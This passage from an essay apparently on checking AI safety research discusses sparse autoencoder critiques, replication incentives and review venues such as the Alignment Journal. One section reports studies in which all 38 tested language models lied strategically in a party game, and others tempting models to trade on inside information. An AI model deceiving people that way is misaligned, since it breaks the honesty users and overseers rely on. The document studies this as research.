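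A more basic flaw is that the penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. A commenter who had previously thought the penalty was exactly right for the job gave the example of an SAE with one feature that has to reproduce the number 2. If its output is x and the loss is (x − 2)² + x, the best output is 1.5, because moving closer to 2 increases the penalty more than it reduces the error.

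Sharkey argued that the two follow-up papers partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quickly and roughly. The papers show that the policy sometimes worked. Measuring how often it worked would require checking what came of all of Conjecture's posts, including those nobody used.

### Testing what the features mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce readable features that reveal little about what the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) tested this on transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for the random and trained models across several model sizes and layers. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

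The experiment gives researchers a comparison to make before they trust a score, but it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. To make this comparison for Goodfire's SAEs, an outsider would have to write new training code, train an SAE on a copy of Llama with random weights, and see whether its labels passed Goodfire's matching test about as often as the labels from Goodfire's SAEs.

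### Deception features

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deceptive are related to lying. They gave language models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side. Other players demand to know its side, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few to reliably compare how often each one lied.

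The finding about inactive features came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, not Goodfire's. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's hosted tool for a separate steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. (They call the SAEs "LlamaScope", which is the name of another group's release.) They searched for features labelled as deceptive and turned each one down to −1 or up to +1. Whichever of these features they adjusted, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was really the leader of the Slugs. As a comparison, they turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas, so the tool could evidently change what the model talked about.

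This is evidence that users of Goodfire's release can't rely on labels to find a feature that controls honesty. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal might play no part when the model itself outputs "I am a Snail". The experiment doesn't rule out an internal signal for lying in Llama, because the SAE covers only one layer and Goodfire had removed some features, including ones related to malicious behaviour. A group of features might also work even if no single feature does.

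A third experiment used SAEs from Goodfire for both Llama models. The researchers wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't make it, or did neither. The overall pattern of features differed between prompts that led to a trade and prompts that led to a refusal. In the smaller SAE, the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions".

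DeLeeuw and colleagues thought that such patterns might help to assess risk. But those labels are about finance, not dishonesty, so the features may have responded to differences in the wording of the prompts. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some large differences will also appear by chance. If the features were independent and none were related to the answers, about 650 would pass a 1 percent significance test. The patterns would be more convincing if they predicted the answers to a new set of prompts.

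Anyone can still analyse the larger SAE, because the researchers had downloaded its weights. But they got the smaller SAE's labels and ran the steering experiments through hosted services that Goodfire no longer supports, so repeating those parts would require other labels and new steering code.

### Reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seem to detect reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text. But the reasoning text also contains stock phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down", and a feature might respond only to those.

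The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE toward representing the phrase. When the features point at right angles to each other, the penalty subtracts half its coefficient from each feature's strength and removes any feature weaker than that. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5. A signal for "wait" with a strength of 1 survives at 0.75. Reasoning spread over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each, has the same total energy (the sum of the squared strengths), but the SAE removes it completely. Ma and colleagues used this simplified model to motivate their experiments, which had three steps.

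1. They picked the 100 features in each SAE that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.
2. They inserted a few of each feature's favourite words into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became noticeably more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset.
3. They took up to 20 of the remaining features from each set-up and asked Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to find counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stayed almost silent.

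None of the 248 features that reached the last step qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 117 features from three other models also failed.

The standard was strict, since a feature had to stay inactive on every misleading phrase and stay active through every rewording. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and also made the final judgments, so a person should check a sample of them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread across many features, which their method wouldn't detect. They also describe the effects of steering as minimal, but strengthening one feature reduced the model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. That is a clear effect, though strengthening the feature may only have disrupted the model.

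Most of the SAEs tested came from Google DeepMind, and none came from Goodfire. The closest match to Goodfire's smaller SAE was another group's SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. All 40 features tested from it failed, although Gemini was highly confident about only 33. This gives users of Goodfire's SAEs a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how those SAEs would perform.

Someone could test this with fairly little compute. Ma and colleagues released their code, and each set-up took about three hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Goodfire's smaller SAE is for a model of similar size, and its weights are still available.

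### How often papers report independent checks

SAEs have had more outside attention than most safety research. Navaie, who proposed the disclosure ladder, also checked whether ten papers on AI alignment cited any independent verification of their central claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. None of them did, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail.

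Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 percent Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a sample of n papers. When the observed rate is zero, the highest such p satisfies

p² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

Dividing by p and rearranging gives

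p = 3.84/(n + 3.84)

since 1.96² is about 3.84. For ten papers, this is 3.84/13.84, or 27.75 percent, which Navaie rounds to 27.8. If none of 30 papers had cited a check, the upper limit would be 3.84/33.84, or 11.35 percent. So the pilot is compatible with a field where more than a quarter of papers cite a check, even if the sample was random.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, so nobody knows whether another reader would have coded them the same way. The ten papers were a small part of a larger planned sample. Four were on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. He didn't choose them as examples of company research, so the result is weak evidence about small companies in particular.

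The measure also misses checks made after publication, because a paper can't cite a replication that doesn't exist yet. Conjecture's interim report would have scored zero, although at least three other people or teams repeated its toy result within six months. Counting later work that cites each paper would give a better estimate of how often anyone checks alignment research.

In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of his eight principles. None of the papers came from Goodfire, Apollo Research, Conjecture, Leap Labs or Irregular. A second person scored three of them, and the two scorers agreed on 83 percent of the 24 scores. The weighted kappa was 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 24 scores. Kappa also measures only how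 consistently two people apply the scale, not whether the scale identifies reliable research.

Navaie writes that scores for independent verification were near zero in all the groups of papers, but his table shows averages from 0 to 1. These averages don't imply that outsiders had verified the work, because a paper could score 1 for careful checking by its own authors.

The full study is meant to cover at least 30 papers and use a second coder recruited from outside. It was still in progress when Navaie published the proposal, and he said he would report it in a follow-up paper.

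### Why outside checks are scarce

Checking someone else's work takes time and computing power, and the reward is usually small. On the forum, the post that repeated Conjecture's toy result had 23 points, while a later one comparing Anthropic's SAEs with another team's had 136. Votes are a crude measure of credit, but a researcher who wants attention has good reason to publish something new. The people who repeated Conjecture's work wanted to use the method, so replication was a first step in their own research. Companies can encourage replication by releasing tools that people want to build on.

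Hostile checks, in which outsiders try to prove a claim wrong, are harder to arrange. A company that invites them before its competitors do risks an embarrassing result, which is part of what Navaie calls a first-mover disadvantage.

Suppose preparing a monitor for outside testing costs a company $50,000, and there is a one in five chance that the testers find a fault that costs it $200,000 in sales. The expected cost is $90,000. If a good result would bring in only $60,000 of new business on average, the company would lose $30,000 on average by being tested before its competitors. Now suppose a large customer, whose business is worth $150,000, refuses to buy any monitor without an outside test. The test is then worthwhile, and competitors who want the same customer have to pay for one too.

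A requirement like this can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the preparation. Navaie therefore recommends grants and bounties for replication, free computing for outside testers, and shared testing software. Journals and conferences could also help authors prepare their code and data for others to use. That help might matter more than the money to a company with a few dozen employees, where the researchers would often have to prepare the release themselves.

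## Conference, journal and paid review

Formal review can give a company some of the outside scrutiny that replication seldom provides, because a few specialists have to read a paper closely before a conference or journal accepts it. An organiser picks the reviewers, the authors answer their criticisms, and an editor or chair decides whether to accept the paper. On a forum, nobody has to read past the summary, and the authors can ignore any comment.

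Acceptance is also a credential. It shows customers who can't follow a paper's mathematics that qualified reviewers approved it. Researchers who might later apply for university posts need formal publications, so a company that lets its staff submit papers is more attractive to them. A journal also keeps a fixed version of the paper, whereas a company can edit its web page at any time.

### The costs of conference review

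Machine learning researchers mostly publish at conferences, which usually have one deadline and one decision date a year. Many conferences ask authors to remove their names from submissions. This is awkward for a company whose paper depends on its own product, because most readers in 2025 would have guessed who wrote a paper about Ember. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for AI alignment research, considers hiding authors' identities hopeless now that most papers appear first as preprints and a language model can help guess who wrote them.

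Reviewers often ask for more experiments, and a company with a few dozen employees has to take people off other work to run them. Neuronpedia hosted Goodfire's larger SAE partly to help researchers run such experiments for ICLR. Some conferences also publish their rejections, so a company may do the extra work and still have its paper publicly rejected. Under the release rule, formal review increases the gains from reputation and feedback, but it also requires more preparation.

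Review can also come too late to influence other researchers. By the time ICLR published the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, Anthropic's team had already published its own results.

The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) described two other weaknesses of conference review when it gave up its single annual deadline on 29 October. A conference has to assign all its reviewers at once, so it tends to choose people who are available rather than those who know the subject. It also has to announce all its decisions together, even when a reviewer hasn't delivered a report or a discussion needs more time. The journal now takes papers all year and lets an editor who knows the topic choose the reviewers. An interpretability paper submitted to any large conference could face the same problems.

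### How the Alignment Journal works

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. The founders had said early in the year submissions would open in April at the earliest. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the project. The eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment.

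The founders complain that machine learning conferences reward short-term capability gains over conceptual understanding, and that forums give deep expert review only to the most popular posts. The Alignment Journal published a tentative plan to improve on both, in which a paper goes through five steps.

1. The authors post a preprint on a standard public repository and submit the paper under their own names.
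2. An editor rejects unsuitable papers without review.
3. The journal announces the remaining papers, and any researcher can volunteer to review one.
4. The reviewers have four weeks to write their reports. They know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who they are, and the discussion is confidential.
5. If the journal accepts the paper, one reviewer writes a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The journal names the reviewers by default.

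The founders of the Alignment Journal eventually want to publish papers within about a month of submission, but they don't expect to manage this at first. The journal's homepage lists four papers under review and no published ones. Two of the four have no reviewers yet. Three are mainly mathematical, including one on when a panel of untrustworthy AI agents can safely approve another agent's actions. The fourth reviews the weaknesses of methods for controlling a superintelligent system.

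### Paying reviewers

Most reviewers work for nothing, and many put it off or do it badly. The Alignment Journal proposed to pay them by a formula that it expects to adjust:

payment = q × ($100 + $20p) + $100w + $300a

Here p is the number of pages, q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, w is the number of weeks before the deadline that the reviewer finishes, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

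The formula rewards care much more than speed. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns $500 more than an ordinary one. A reviewer would have to finish five weeks early to earn that much for speed, and the deadline is only four weeks. However, the page count excludes appendices, where machine learning researchers often put the details of their data and settings. A reviewer who wants to know how a company tuned its method may have to read the appendices without extra pay, unless the editor judges the review excellent.

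The founders think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the review would add 1.5 to 6 percent. The journal plans to charge authors nothing, so a small company would mainly spend staff time.

Payment may also cause problems. Reviewers may suspect that favourable reviews earn more, and editors may overpay their friends. Some experts can't accept the money, including most employees of the British government's AI Security Institute. They would be obvious reviewers for a paper on evaluations. The journal intends to let experts who can't be paid direct the money to a charity instead.

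The founders tried a simpler pay scale on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies after the conference. This is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because the conference's deadlines could explain the prompt reports. The organisers had also not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

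### Abstracts written by reviewers

Readers normally learn only that a paper passed review, not what concerns the reviewers had. The public summary, or reviewer abstract, is meant to preserve some of those concerns. The instructions for ODYSSEY suggested 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a weakness rather than just call the paper weak.

One of the ODYSSEY papers, Aryeh Brill's *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, models how a system divides limited capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that help with all tasks. According to the abstract, general capabilities appear abruptly above a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, considered this the most important result, but pointed out that nothing in the model learns and that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits suddenly appear. Saurous also said it was unclear which parameter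 values are realistic. These details help readers decide whether to rely on the result.

A reviewer's summary would have helped readers of Goodfire's SAE announcement. The reviewer would probably have pointed out the missing comparisons and training code. The Alignment Journal asks reviewers to warn readers when authors haven't shared the materials needed to reproduce their work.

A company could still avoid an unflattering summary, because authors who can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes neither. Because the journal announces papers under review, outsiders could infer that the journal had rejected the paper or the company had withdrawn it, but they wouldn't know why. If the journal rejects a paper, the authors may publish the review discussion, and reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere.

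Reviewers who recommend acceptance can expect the journal to publish their names, while those whose criticism leads to a rejection stay anonymous. Anonymity protects a junior researcher who criticises a company that might otherwise hire them. The founders acknowledge that it also lets a reviewer unfairly block a good paper without being identified.

### Which company papers would qualify

The Alignment Journal seeks claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Examples are a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be proved wrong. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. Much of what small safety companies publish would not meet this standard, because it describes what they found in a particular model or how well a tool worked. The judgements below are inferences from the journal's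 rules, not decisions by its editors.

| Company output | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's SAEs for Llama | Reject without review | The release describes tools for two models and makes no formal claim about what such tools can establish |
| Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5 | Reject without review | The rules exclude tests of a model's tendencies that add no theory or concept |
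| Tom McGrath's essay on intentional design | Reject without review | The essay sets out an agenda and gives no full algorithm |
| Irregular's security tests | Reject for now | The journal is unlikely to review security engineering at present |
| Conjecture's toy experiment with SAEs | Possibly review | Conjecture could state a general claim about when an SAE recovers hidden features |
| Apollo's loss-landscape framework | Probably review | The framework is about networks in general |

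Apollo might get its evaluations accepted by adding an argument about what such tests can and can't establish. The journal says it especially welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so it has not ruled out such work. But the companies' customers mostly want to know how a specific model behaves, and a paper that answers only that question will have to be published elsewhere.

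Authors can't publish the same work in the journal and at a conference. A company could send a short version to a conference first and later submit a much deeper one to the journal, but adding proofs it had left out or extra background wouldn't be enough.

### Objections to the name and scope

When the founders announced the project, one reader asked why they had chosen the name "AI alignment". The reader took alignment to mean matching an AI system's values to human values, whereas much theoretical safety research covers other questions, such as which systems are safe because they don't pursue goals without limit. The founders had already described the label as broad and often contested in the announcement. They kept it, and the published scope is wide enough to include work on agency, generalisation and interpretability that isn't directly about values.

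Another reader thought the main open questions in alignment were philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept very speculative work, including ideas that were not yet clear to their own author. The founders replied that they could review a field well only if they had a good editor in it. They worried that a new technical journal would lose credibility if it seemed soft. They asked whether review would improve such work, and invited someone to compile examples of the philosophy the journal should publish. The reader admitted that some of his own exploratory writing probably didn't belong in a journal.

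The journal now welcomes moral philosophy and decision theory, but it still requires arguments precise enough that they could be wrong, which excludes many early ideas. Conjecture favoured short, tentative posts, so the journal would have been useful to it only after somebody had turned a post into a definite claim. Its work on sparse autoencoders developed in roughly this way, although a conference published the result.

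The journal's founders said they had no plans to support replications of experiments at first, because they wanted a narrow, theoretical scope, but the later rules invite refutations of published results. A researcher might therefore get a paper into the journal more easily by showing that a company's claim was false than by repeating the experiment and confirming the claim.

### Conflicts of interest

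Several people connected with the journal also work for companies. Senior editor Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tim Rudner, another senior editor, is chief scientist at Vijil. Jacob Tsimerman, who advises the journal, works on AI safety at OpenAI. If Apollo submitted a paper that criticised a Google model, Van Roy would have an obvious conflict of interest.

The Alignment Journal's early plan listed its conflict-of-interest policy as undecided. The journal has since said that an adviser may serve as an ombudsman and hear complaints against editors. An ombudsman helps after something has gone wrong, but doesn't set rules for when an editor should step aside or what an author should declare.

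Philanthropic funds pay for the journal, and the company NTT Research provides in-kind support. A reader asked what would happen if AI developers offered money in the hope of making capability tests more prestigious. One of the journal's founders thought the money would not be worth the risk of bias. He said that if the journal accepted it, it would at least need to attach a disclosure to every paper written by the donor's employees and have rules to keep the editor and reviewers impartial. He was more open to personal donations from the developers' current or former employees.

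### The Unjournal

The Unjournal, which mainly covers economics and social science, pays experts to evaluate research that is already online and rate it numerically. It publishes their reports with the authors' responses. It doesn't accept or reject papers, and authors can submit the same work to a journal at any time.

Review of the kind The Unjournal runs would suit companies that publish on their own websites. They could get an expert assessment without waiting for a conference deadline or giving up the chance to publish elsewhere. Readers would also see the criticism in full, whereas the Alignment Journal will normally publish only a summary, and only for papers it accepts. The Unjournal has found limitations in research its own supporters care about, such as a study that combined evidence on two mental health charities, StrongMinds and Friendship Bench.

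The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (April 2026) asked whether The Unjournal should cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. It also asked whether to evaluate Toby Ord's post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which draws numerical conclusions from companies' redacted charts. Evaluating the post would have been a useful trial, because small companies publish many of their claims in posts rather than papers.

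### Reviews written by AI

Human experts are expensive and slow, so conferences have begun to test AI reviewers. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score or recommendation. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by providing free use of its models. The Alignment Journal reports that in a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. On a scale from −2 to +2, the AI reviews led by 0.67 on finding technical errors. They were worse at keeping minor issues in proportion and made more technical mistakes of their own.

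Of the reviewers who responded, 46.6 percent said the AI caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49.4 percent said it missed things that people would catch. Only 13.8 percent said it changed their evaluation. These are the opinions of reviewers who chose to answer, and a confident review can seem more accurate than it is.

The organisers also ran a more direct test, using a language model to plant errors in 120 accepted papers and checking whether the AI reviewer found them. Its average detection rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of the same kind of model given a single prompt. The planted errors were all in the text, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewer would find a fault in a company's code.

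The Unjournal has compared AI evaluations directly with those of its paid experts, using roughly 33 to 45 paired evaluations and five models. According to the Alignment Journal, overall ratings from the strongest models, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Older and smaller models did much worse. The results are very preliminary, and samples of this size leave a lot of room for error. If 40 pairs gave a correlation r of 0.5, for example, the usual 95 percent interval would come from

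½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ± 1.96/√(40 − 3)

This gives 0.549 ± 0.322, which converts back to correlations between 0.22 and 0.70. The true agreement could be weak or strong.

Similar ratings also don't mean the AI and the expert found the same faults. One might mark a paper down for a weak comparison and the other for poor writing. The papers came from social science, where reviewers look for different problems than they would in a paper on a model's internal activity. A company therefore couldn't use these results to claim that GPT-5 Pro's good rating of its monitor is as informative as an expert's opinion.

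The Alignment Journal plans to use AI mainly to support people. It is developing a system to flag mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm, and another to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields. Reviewers may use chatbots, but will probably see the journal's AI report only after submitting their reviews, so it doesn't shape their first opinion. The journal may later offer reviewers private AI feedback on their drafts. When ICLR tried this on more than 20,000 reviews in 2025, 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Human judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time.

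### Faults that reviewers can and can't find

Reviewers are best at finding errors in an argument, since the argument is in front of them. A careful reader of Conjecture's interim report might have caught the mistake in its sparsity penalty before the follow-up project revealed it. An AI reviewer might also find such a mistake at very little cost, but an expert is more likely to know whether it affects the conclusion.

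Missing comparisons are fairly easy to notice too, and a conference or journal can refuse to accept the paper until the authors add them. The Unjournal can only publish the criticism, which may be enough if customers read it.

Faulty code is much harder to find, because even an expert can't spot a bug by reading a paper that doesn't mention it, and reviewers seldom have time to run the code. The Alignment Journal strongly encourages authors to share their code but doesn't require it. The journal has considered a proposal to let AI agents check reviewers' claims against the code, but expects only modest benefits for now.

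Formal review does almost nothing about negative results that a company never submits. A reviewer can ask how many other methods the authors tried, but has to rely on their answer. A reader suggested that the Alignment Journal accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knows the results. One of the journal's founders considered this a low priority because he expected theoretical work to be less vulnerable to selective publication. That may be true of theorems, but a company testing its own product has a financial reason to withhold a bad result.

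Undeclared interests are also hard to spot from a manuscript. A reviewer who read only the first version of Epoch AI's paper on FrontierMath would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had paid for the work. Conferences that hide authors' names make such interests even harder to spot, because reviewers aren't supposed to know that a paper praising a monitor comes from the company that sells it. A venue can require authors to declare their interests and can retract papers whose authors lied.
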